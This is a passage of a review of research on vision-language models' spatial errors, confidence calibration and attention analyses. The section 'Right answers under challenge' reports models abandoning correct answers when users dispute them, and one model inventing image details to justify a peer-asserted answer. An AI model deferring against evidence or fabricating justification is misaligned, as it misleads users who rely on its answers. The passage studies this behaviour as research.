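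Their results show why that label is uncertain. They take much higher accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" than on those whose answer is "no" as a sign that a model is probably relying on language. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on reasoning based on scene graphs cut its shortcut rate to 22%, the lowest of the nine, but widened the gap between "yes" and "no" questions from 5 points to 21. The two measures therefore conflict on whether fine-tuning made the model rely less on expectations.

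### Right answers under challenge

A third test is to dispute a right answer without changing the picture. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) did this with GRIP, a benchmark of 100,000 computer-drawn images of subjects such as stacked blocks, gears and mazes. The program that draws each image also calculates the answers, so there are no labeling mistakes. Each image has five questions of increasing difficulty. For a stack of blocks, the first is how many blocks there are, and the last is whether the stack would be stable without the top one.

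Ten hosted models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 41.3% and 68.9%. Some of that needs no vision, because always giving the most frequent answer to each kind of question would score 34.2% on average. Jawaid and colleagues therefore corrected each score:

$$a_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is this constant-answer baseline. A score of 60% where the baseline is 40% becomes 33%. After the correction, which they made separately for each kind of question, the ten models ranged from 4.8% to 50.7%.

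On the last question, which was hypothetical, four of the ten models did worse than the baseline. For one maze that the question changed, six of the nine wrong answers were that the result would "stay the same", which is what a model would answer if it ignored the change.

To challenge each model, the researchers showed it the same image and question along with its earlier answer. They then either asserted a different answer, with or without a reason, or asked whether the model was sure. The asserted answer was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. In a control, they asked only for a final answer, and the figures below subtract the changes that occurred there.

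| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.9% | 6.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 57.1% | 10.8 points | 28.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.0% | 36.2 points | 35.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.4% | 37.9 points | 58.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.2% | 66.4 points | 53.3 points |
| Inkling | 41.3% | 72.8 points | 58.2 points |

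A model that compared a claim with the picture would reject false claims and accept true ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, but Sonnet abandoned far more of its right answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned the fewest, but that doesn't prove it checked them. It also accepted the fewest true corrections, as would a model that tended to keep its answers whether or not they were right.

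Much of this looks like deference rather than poor vision. In the control, the models abandoned at most about 2% of their correct answers, so the answers were stable until someone disputed them. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 71% of its correct answers even on the first question, which only requires reading something directly from the image. Grok 4.6 abandoned 2% on that question and 26% on the last, which suggests that it deferred mainly when it had less evidence.

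A model that defers to a user can also be failing to check the image. In a related experiment, Jawaid and colleagues showed models three matching, invented answers attributed to peers. One model gave up its right answer and justified the new one by describing three neighboring holes. Its stated confidence did not change. Checking the image would have shown that the holes were not there.

These rates may overstate how easily the models give in when challenged in ordinary use. Jawaid and colleagues set nine of the ten models to little or no reasoning, and in the main challenge they asked only for an answer, whether it had changed, and a confidence score.

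### Telling models to check

If models can check their answers but usually don't, asking them to reason step by step or review their work should help. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes, with about 21 objects in an average picture. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and 3D geometry. The best of more than 25 models on the multiple-choice version, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93%, compared with 87.57% for people and 25% for guessing. When models had to write their own answers, the best, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.93%, compared with 64.93% for people. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

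People got only 50% of the open-ended depth questions right, so some of the questions may be ambiguous or the marking too strict. For one picture of garden seats, the expected answer is "an irregular shape", but three models described a U shape, which is more specific.

Wasi and colleagues tested the prompting methods on 150 of the questions.

| Multiple-choice accuracy | InternVL3-78B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
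|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.0% | 54.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 36.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then review | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Several cooperating agents | not tested | 57.3% |

With 150 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 4 points, so only Gemini's 18-point drop with step-by-step reasoning is clearly more than noise. Reviewing the first answer reversed that drop. Gemini answered four more of the 150 questions correctly with review than with a direct answer, and also four more with multiple agents. On open-ended questions, InternVL3-78B's score fell from 31% with a direct answer to 22% with reasoning and review.

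The agent system is a poor test of checking because only its first agent sees the image. That agent describes the picture in words, others turn the description into lists of objects and relations, and the last agent answers from those lists. If the first agent gives the wrong position for the cup, no later agent can check the image to find the mistake.

The system's most striking result is also doubtful. Agents apparently raised Gemini's open-ended accuracy on orientation questions from 0% to 36%. But Gemini scored 32% without agents on the benchmark's full set of orientation questions, so the 0% baseline is probably wrong. Gemini's reported baseline on size questions is 25%, which is impossible if the category had the 25 questions it should have had, because 25% of 25 is not a whole number. Overall, Gemini scored 31.3% with agents, about the same as its 30.9% without them on all 1,400 questions.

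Fine-tuning appears to help more, but the scores before training are inconsistent. After Wasi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 560 of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose from 25.6% to 36.6% on multiple choice and barely changed on open-ended questions, from 34.4% to 35.5%. In the main results, the same model scored 41.4% on multiple choice and 12.9% on open-ended questions without fine-tuning. The trained version was compressed to save memory, which may explain part of the difference but not the much higher open-ended score. Gains of 5 to 12 points on three other spatial benchmarks are better evidence that the training taught something general.

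### Proposed causes of the errors

The paper's appendix on errors comes close to the popular explanation. It groups the mistakes into classes and proposes a "root cause" for each:

| Mistake | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Choosing the most prominent of several similar objects | The network blends the features of neighboring objects |
| Judging size by what is typical of the objects | Models learn the usual sizes of things but get little training in geometry |
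| Missing thin or partly hidden objects | The network loses fine detail when it combines features |
| Judging a crosswalk safe from its stripes, without regard to the traffic light | Training rewards plausible text, whatever the picture shows |
| Explaining that an object leans "because the surface is slippery" | Training rewards fluent text and doesn't require visible evidence |

The accuracy scores are measurements, and the left-hand column lists what Wasi and colleagues noticed when they read the models' answers. They give examples but do not count how often each mistake occurs. The right-hand column is conjecture, since they did not vary the network's design or its pretraining objective to see whether the mistakes changed.

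The claim about size priors is plausible. The researchers describe models that judge an aeroplane larger than a person even when the aeroplane is unusually small. Replacing the aeroplane with a plain block would show whether familiarity causes the error. Familiarity cannot explain every mistake about scale, because size also misled some models in Min and colleagues' pictures of cubes and spheres, which have no usual size.

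A model cannot minimize its training loss just by giving plausible answers, because next-token prediction heavily penalizes the usual answer whenever a caption describes an unusual arrangement. The claim in the appendix that a reasonable-sounding answer is enough therefore goes too far.

### Changing the picture after the model has written

Models can contradict themselves because the question confused them, and can abandon answers out of deference. A more direct test is to let a model write its reasoning, change the picture, and see whether the answer changes. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) did this with pairs of pictures that show the same two overlapping shapes but differ in which is in front. Zhang removed the concluding sentence from the model's reasoning about one picture, then substituted the other picture before the model answered. The effect of the image is how much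 more often the model gives the first picture's correct answer when it sees the first picture than when it sees the second. This is 100 percentage points if the answer always follows the picture and zero if the picture makes no difference.

| Model | Effect of the image on a direct answer | Effect after the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 76.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 points | 8.4 points |
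| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |

The first two models clearly used the picture when they answered directly, so at least some models do check the scene. After writing a description, though, both answered almost entirely from it. On photographs and their mirror images, the average effect fell from 69.6 points to 3.4.

A model's own description of a scene is often wrong, which makes it unsafe to rely on. Zhang examined 3,014 questions that open models answered correctly at first but got wrong after step-by-step reasoning. In 57% of them, the reasoning ended in a false statement about which shape was in front. Showing the models the image again after they had reasoned recovered at most 0.8 points of accuracy, and neutral filler text of the same length did little harm. The models still had access to the image, and the content of their reasoning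 caused the errors. This may be why step-by-step prompting helped the models in SpatiaLab so little.

Mistakes about the meaning of words explain a smaller share. In another 24% of the 3,014 cases, the model wrote a true relation and then chose the wrong answer, mostly when the question reversed the relation. For example, a model might write that the square is in front of the circle, and then have to answer whether the circle is behind the square. Models got 29.5% of such questions wrong after writing a true relation, compared with 2.4% when the question only restated it.

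Zhang also tested six leading closed models on a harder set. When the new picture contradicted their correct description of the old one, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture, which is grounded checking. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their own text, as the open models had. Zhang had queried those three with reasoning switched off, whereas Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering (it is unknown whether Gemini did). The second round of reasoning may explain why the first group followed the picture, but the two groups also differ in how their developers built them.

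## Why the wrong answers come with high confidence

To account for high confidence, the popular explanation still needs the premise that a familiar pattern gives an answer a high probability whether or not the answer matches the picture. Whether this premise is true depends partly on what "confidence" means.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose a model answers, "The cup is on the table." Its token probability is the probability it gave to the word "on", perhaps 66%. Its stated confidence is what it writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "9 out of 10". Its tone is how sure the sentence sounds to a reader. If the model always writes its most probable word, the sentence sounds equally sure whether that word had a probability of 51% or 99%.

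*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on degraded images. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, even though its accuracy fell to 22% in one low-light condition.

Its internal confidence in the same answers was far more informative. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99, while stated confidence was near 0.5 in most conditions. Each condition had only about 100 images, but the difference is large.

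### How a calibrated model becomes overconfident

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

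Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total.

A model that ignores the picture and always answers "on" with 95% probability has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on everyday photographs in which 95% of the cups are on tables. On a balanced set of contrast pairs, it gives the same answer with the same confidence but is right only half the time.

| Share of pictures with the cup on the table | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
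|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (everyday photographs) | 95% | 95% | none |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 50% (contrast pairs) | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| 0% (only unusual pictures) | 0% | 95% | 95 points |

Next-token prediction rewards a model that doesn't use the image for basing its confidence on common scenes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that, by one measure, miscalibration is small after pretraining. Confidence learned from common scenes can therefore be accurate on average but misleading when a scene is unusual.

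A low ECE doesn't prove that a model used the image. *VLAConf* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, warns that calibration error can favor a nearly constant prediction when success is common. Figures from *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026), which measured the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B on thirteen benchmarks, many of them mathematical, illustrate the problem. The model was right 92% of the time on CLEVR, which uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with an ECE of 2.5 points, but only 17% of the time on MathVision, with an ECE of 79 points. A model with the same accuracy that claimed about 95% confidence on every question would have nearly the same ECE on each benchmark.

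AUROC can distinguish a model that ignores the picture from one that uses it but relies too much on expectation. Suppose the second model has the same 95% prior for "on", and every picture is 10 times as likely given one answer as given the other. When the picture favors "under", the model gives "on" a probability of 66%, as in the earlier example. When the picture favors "on", the probability rises to 99.5%. The model therefore always answers "on", but with less confidence when the picture favors "under".

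| On balanced contrast pairs | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the picture | 50% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Sees the picture but keeps the everyday prior | 50% | 82% | 0.91 |

Both models are badly overconfident and give identical answers. Only the second has a confidence that could warn a user which answers to doubt.

### When the picture is hidden or degraded

Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath questions that need them, and Qwen3-VL-4B's average stated confidence fell only from 93% to 70%. This suggests that much of its confidence did not depend on the picture. Without a picture, relying on a strong prior can be reasonable, as it is for a cup and a table, but these questions had become unanswerable.

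In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), bad visibility had little effect on the confidence of two smaller models. In fog that limited visibility to about two meters, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time and InternVL3.5-2B 26%. Their average stated confidence ranged from 73% to 99%, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Qwen3-VL-2B's average was highest, at 96%, when the prompt told the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear.

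The models' answers did reflect the fog to some extent. As accuracy fell, they more often chose to decline when that option gave the reason. Some models chose a plain "I don't know" much less often. A confidence score may therefore understate what a model can report about a bad image.

Removing the image can raise a model's confidence. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 to 95 when the mammogram was blank or absent, while its confidence in the correct label fell to 10 or less. The model seems to have a strong default answer, which it gives less confidently when it has the real image.

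Studies of token probability have more mixed results. When Lan and colleagues removed the images from 149 questions about objects that were present, the average probability of "yes" fell close to the point where the model would switch to "no". In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, confidence stayed stable while accuracy fell sharply as noise covered the decisive part of the image. That confidence measure is an average over every token in a response, so words that are easy to predict from the preceding text may keep it high even when the answer itself is uncertain.

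Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that each question was about. Across six models and three benchmarks, this barely changed the next-token probabilities for 40–97% of the questions. Blurring the whole image nearly always changed them in Qwen3-VL-8B, so that model was using the image, though often not the region the question was about. Some blurred regions may still have shown enough to answer the question.

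Zhang also shows six cases in which three models gave wrong answers with more than 99% probability and the blur made almost no difference. These are clear examples of confident errors that don't depend on the relevant evidence, but they were selected, so they don't show how common such errors are. Plain token probability was still the best warning of an error in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

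### Spatial questions and unexpected pictures

*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Imran and Lee, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of confidence estimates on spatial relations. Imran and Lee used two old models, BLIP-2 and CLIP, and 312 test items from VSR, a benchmark that pairs photographs with claims such as "the dog is left of the person". An existing method that estimates confidence from a model's consistency over five prompts and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 for both models, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

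Imran and Lee then located the objects with a separate detector and trained a classifier on four signals: whether the detected positions agreed with the model's answer, how much the objects overlapped, how clearly the detector found them, and the model's token probability. The AUROC rose to 0.67 for BLIP-2 and 0.58 for CLIP. Token probability added almost nothing for BLIP-2, which still scored 0.67 without it. But the detector's positions alone were also no better than chance (0.49), so the gain came from combining several signals.

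The two models were right only 49–54% of the time. If a model is guessing, its right answers are luck, and no internal signal could distinguish them from its wrong ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about newer models that can judge simple relations.

Results from LLaVA-1.5 suggest that confidence can be useful. Chen and colleagues found that on the What'sUp photographs, the model's token probability and accuracy were both much higher for "left" and "right" than for other relations. In their opening example, a model answers that a book is to the left of a candle when the book is behind the candle, but its confidence is only 0.27. AdaptVis, their method for adjusting attention, relies on such differences in confidence.

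This finding also complicates the missing premise. The relations with lower confidence included "on", the usual position of a mug relative to a table. If familiar arrangements always produced high confidence, confidence should have been higher for "on" than for "left" and "right". LLaVA-1.5's confidence seems to have varied with the relation rather than with the arrangement of objects. However, the comparison is between groups of pictures, so it doesn't show whether confidence separates right from wrong answers within a single relation.

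*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 15% of counting questions about altered images correctly and gave the expected but wrong answer to 84.5%. To be calibrated on those questions, GPT-5 would need an average confidence of about 15%. Measurements of models' actual confidence on pictures that contradict expectation are hard to find, as are calibration studies on contrast pairs of everyday objects. Recording the probabilities a model assigns to "on" and "under" for both pictures in each What'sUp pair would test the cup example directly.

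Evidence on newer closed models comes from a different task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) had four models judge whether images presented as legal evidence were real or synthetic. All four were less accurate when they stated higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but 29% at level 7, which it chose far more often. Detecting synthetic images differs from locating objects, so this pattern may not hold for spatial questions.

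### Training that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading reward guessing over expressing doubt. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a blind guess among the four What'sUp captions earns a quarter of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

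Penalizing mistakes would change the incentive. If a wrong answer lost $c$ points, answering would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeded $c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, because adding a few specialized tests would not change the overall incentive.

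The argument about grading incentives is mainly about text, but the incentive applies equally to images. It explains why a model answers in an assured tone when it could decline. It doesn't explain a high token probability, since a model can answer "on" while assigning that word a probability of only 51%.

Reinforcement learning may supply that part. Suppose the evidence makes "on" right 66% of the time, and the model answers "on" with probability $q$. Next-token prediction has its lowest loss at $q = 66\%$. If training instead pays one point for each right answer, the expected reward is

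$$0.66q + 0.34(1-q) = 0.34 + 0.32q$$

which is highest at $q = 100\%$. The model does best by becoming certain, although the evidence has not improved. Real training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also concludes from a theoretical analysis that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers causes overconfidence.

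Adding a reward for calibration helps, but not reliably. In *EmoCaliber* (2025), a model learning to identify emotions in images was penalized for the squared gap between its stated confidence and its correctness, but its confidence still clustered above 90%. The researchers attribute this partly to GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward when responses in a group have similar rewards. Changing both the confidence reward and the training algorithm solved the problem, while either change alone did not.

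Xiao and colleagues had more success by training separate confidence scores for vision and reasoning. Qwen3-VL-4B's expected calibration error fell from 42 points to 10, and its confidence on DynaMath questions without their images fell to 22%. The trained model could evidently detect when an image was missing.

This model was much less sensitive to errors of detail. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested it and the original model in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using descriptions in which one visual fact, such as an object's position or color, was either true or false. The false version lowered stated confidence by less than 6 points on average in both models. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the particular answer.

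### What longer reasoning does to confidence

Reasoning can make a model more accurate while making its token probability less useful as a measure of confidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured how well two confidence measures, token probability and agreement, rank right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics.

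| | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 70% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Version trained to reason | 80% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers likely come with high confidence because the model's written reasoning already contains the answer. Once a model has written that the cup is on the table, "on" is easy to predict, whether or not the statement is true. Welch and colleagues tested this on open-ended questions about photographs by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning. The ranking score of token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the high confidence.

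Stated confidence also often fails to reflect doubts expressed in the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues measured stated confidence just before and just after Qwen3-VL-4B wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". It changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases, and overall it did not tend to fall.

Agreement between samples looks like a better guide, but none of Welch and colleagues' four datasets is specifically about spatial relations. Agreement could also fail on the errors that the popular explanation predicts, because a model that always completes the same pattern would answer "on" in all ten samples, even when the cup is under the table.

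## Which parts of the image models attend to, and what that shows

The fourth premise of the popular explanation is that attention analyses confirm it. The main evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who recorded where LLaVA-1.5 attends as it answers questions about the What'sUp photographs. Their study appeared in 2025, but LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and some newer models make almost no mistakes on photographs of this kind.

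### How much attention the image gets

Visual tokens make up nine tenths of LLaVA-1.5's input but get only about a tenth of its attention, so the average text token gets about 81 times as much attention as the average visual token. The obvious explanation for the model's errors about position is that it hardly uses the image.

When Chen and colleagues increased attention to all the visual tokens evenly, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on photographs of objects on, under or beside furniture, and from 73.1% to 70.9% on photographs of two objects on a tabletop. They also found that the total attention on the image predicted whether an answer was correct less well than the probability the model gave that answer. The highest weight on any single visual token was a better predictor than the average weight, which suggests that where the attention falls matters more than how much there is.

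A model can also rely heavily on the image while giving it only a small share of attention. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt. That token can get visual information directly from the image tokens, or indirectly from question tokens that attended to them in earlier layers. The last token's attention to the image doesn't include the indirect route.

### Where the attention falls

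Chen and colleagues used YOLO, an object detector, to draw boxes around the objects mentioned in each question. They measured how much the model's attention overlapped these boxes and how well that overlap predicted a correct answer. The table shows how well overlap predicts correctness as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Layer of LLaVA-1.5 | Objects on, under or beside furniture | Two objects on a tabletop |
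|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 32 (last) | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The overlap at layer 17 separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly in the furniture photographs, but much less well in ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to YOLO, which missed some objects, drew some boxes too large and in one case labeled an elephant as a man.

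In some errors the model gave the right object too little attention, and in others it attended to irrelevant objects. In the published abstract, Chen and colleagues say only that errors "often coincide" with misdirected attention, which is as much as the overlap measurements can show.

Even the AUROC of 0.95 may overstate the connection between overlap and correctness. LLaVA-1.5 was much better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under", and overlap may also differ between these relations for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. For example, an object under a table is partly in shadow and lies inside or close to the table's own box. Overlap would then predict correctness across all the photographs even if it made no difference among photographs of the same relation. Calculating the AUROC separately for each relation would rule this out.

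### Sharpening and smoothing the attention

If misplaced attention causes errors, moving the attention should correct some of them. Chen and colleagues tried this with a method called ScalingVis, which multiplies the last token's attention scores for the visual tokens by a coefficient before the softmax turns them into weights. It does this in every head and layer and requires no training. For three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the effect is:

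| Coefficient | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

A coefficient above 1 concentrates attention on the patches that already get the most, while one below 1 spreads it more evenly across patches.

In the model, the patches share the softmax with text tokens, whose scores ScalingVis leaves unchanged. With one text token scoring 3, the three patches start with 36% of the attention between them. Doubling their scores raises that share to 76%, and halving them lowers it to 21%. Whether doubling raises or lowers the share depends on the sign of the patches' scores. If the patches score −1, −2 and −3 and the text token scores 0, the starting weights are identical, but doubling cuts the patches' share from 36% to 14%. ScalingVis therefore changes how much attention the image gets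 as well as where it goes, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show which change was responsible.

Sharpening the model's attention worked best on every set of ordinary photographs, and smoothing it worked best in most cases on the staged ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model already attends to roughly the right place in familiar scenes but needs to attend to more of the picture in unfamiliar ones.

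Their second method, AdaptVis, makes this choice for each question. The model first answers normally. AdaptVis then smooths the attention if the probability of that answer is below a threshold, and sharpens it if the probability is above it. This takes 1.64 times as long as answering normally, compared with 1.02 times for ScalingVis.

| Accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 | With AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | With AdaptVis |
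|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, furniture | 60.3% | 84.9% | 48.2% | 98.2% |
| What'sUp, tabletop | 73.1% | 83.8% | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| COCO, one object | 53.0% | 53.6% | 59.7% | 63.1% |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2% | 59.9% | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9% | 42.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8% | 48.1% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| VSR | 62.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 62.7% |

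The 50-point gain in the study's abstract is the largest of these 14, and the median is about 6 points. For LLaVA-1.6 on the furniture photographs, ScalingVis alone added 48.8 points, so adapting to confidence added little more. On the Visual Genome photographs with two objects, LLaVA-1.6's improved score of 17.2% is about the same as random guessing among the six options.

Much of the gain also depends on tuning. For each set of photographs, Chen and colleagues used a random 20% to choose the best coefficients from five values between 0.5 and 2. They tuned AdaptVis's threshold in the same way on the What'sUp sets. When they used the same settings for four sets with LLaVA-1.5, the 24.6-point gain on the furniture photographs disappeared and the other three gains were between 0.6 and 3.4 points. They present this as evidence that the method generalizes, but acknowledge that the need for tuning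 limits its use.

The stricter scores for the same photographs are inconsistent with the score for individual photographs. If LLaVA-1.6 got 98.2% of the furniture photographs right, at most about 7% of the sets of four could contain a mistake, yet the study reports that the model got only 57% of the sets entirely right. Taking out a random fifth of the photographs for tuning would have broken up many of the sets, which may explain the discrepancy.

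### Better looking or different default answers

Raising the coefficient made LLaVA-1.5 more accurate on "left" and "right", and lowering it made the model more accurate on the other relations. This suggests another reason sharpening helps with ordinary photographs. In the Visual Genome photographs with two objects, the answer to 264 of the 291 questions is "left" or "right", so a method that helps with those two words will raise the score whether or not the scenes are familiar.

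The coefficient may therefore work partly by changing which words the model favors. If LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "left" or "right" by default, weakening that tendency would let it use the information it already has about "on" and "under", even if its attention to the image did not improve. Applying the same coefficients to a blank image would show how much of the effect is a change in the default answer.

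One of Chen and colleagues' tests suggests that attention is only part of the problem. They reduced the options to two and asked LLaVA-1.5 where an object, such as a beer bottle, was in relation to an armchair. It was right 76.4% of the time. When they asked where the armchair was in relation to the bottle, accuracy fell to 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Smoothing the attention raised it only to 38.8%. The photographs were the same, so the model probably had trouble working out which object the question was about, as newer models did in the tests that swapped the two objects.

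### Attention heads for spatial questions

Chen and colleagues changed every attention head in the same way, although different heads do different work. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that specialize in spatial questions. They broke 1,142 questions into 3,759 steps and labeled each step with the abilities it requires, such as recognizing objects, perceiving positions or comparing relations. They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the outputs of a model's heads and calculated how much each head contributed to the prediction.

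In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, less than 1% of the heads had an importance score above 0.001 for perceiving positions, and likewise for comparing relations. Ma and colleagues suggest that this scarcity helps explain why models are weak at spatial reasoning. But the figure was also below 1% for four of the other six abilities, including arithmetic and recalling knowledge, so by this count spatial heads are not unusually rare. A few heads may also be enough for spatial reasoning. In addition, the classifier identifies heads whose outputs differ between kinds of step, so a head that responds to the word "left" in the answer would score highly whether or not it helps the model find anything in the picture.

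Turning heads off is a better test of whether they matter. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the position heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy on steps that require perceiving positions was 53.4%, compared with 75.9% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. On 200 questions from VSR, accuracy fell from 62% to 22%. VSR's questions have two possible answers, so a model that had lost only its spatial ability should still score about 50%. The score of 22% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, and that these heads affect more than spatial ability.

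Strengthening the spatial heads raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.3 points across three models and four benchmarks. With 200 questions per benchmark, the standard error is about 3 points, so no single gain is distinguishable from noise.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, asked whether the heads a model uses to draw a box around an object are also the ones it uses to say where the object is relative to another. They took up to 50 What'sUp photographs per model and used an image editor to remove one object from each. They then ran the model on the edited photograph but replaced one head's output with its output for the original. Their measure is the share of the damage that this one head repairs:

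$$\text{MF} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. Suppose removing the object raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5. If restoring one head's output then lowers it to 1.2, it has reversed 30% of the increase.

Only a few heads repaired much, and they were mostly different for the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, just two heads were among the ten most important for both drawing boxes and naming relations. But turning off the box-drawing heads also made the model much worse at naming relations, so the tasks are not independent. Many attention maps in studies of spatial errors are averaged over all heads, which mixes these functions.

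### Attention in cluttered pictures

Clutter can spread attention out, whatever a model expects to see. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, measured two kinds of clutter: how much of a picture consists of edges, and how varied its colors are. They compared these with the entropy of the attention weights $a_i$ over the patches:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Attention entropy is higher when attention is spread more evenly over the image patches. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, entropy rose with both kinds of clutter, and accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% as entropy rose from 5.1 to 6.8. Those entropy values correspond to attention spread evenly over about 160 and 900 patches, respectively.

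This is another correlation with more than one possible cause. Qwen2.5-VL turns larger images into more visual tokens, which raises the maximum possible entropy of its attention, and cluttered images may also be harder for reasons other than attention. Ge and colleagues found that removing the clutter helps. Their method divides a model's attention when answering the question by its attention when asked for a general description, keeps the regions where the ratio is highest, masks the rest, and crops and enlarges the result. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose from 75.0% to 81.9%.

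Enlarging a region also gives the model more pixels for each letter or object, so better resolution may explain part of the gain. Spatial relations pose another problem for this method, because masking the table would make it impossible to say whether the cup is on it.

### Whether attention weights explain an answer

Researchers were already disputing how well attention weights explain a model's predictions before vision-language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on a range of text tasks. The attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change in each input would change the output. Jain and Wallace could also replace a model's attention with a very different distribution and get an equivalent prediction.

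Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to account for the whole model. They trained recurrent networks, an older design, to make predictions similar to the original models' but with different attention patterns. They found such patterns, but these did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence doesn't prove that the original attention was uninformative.

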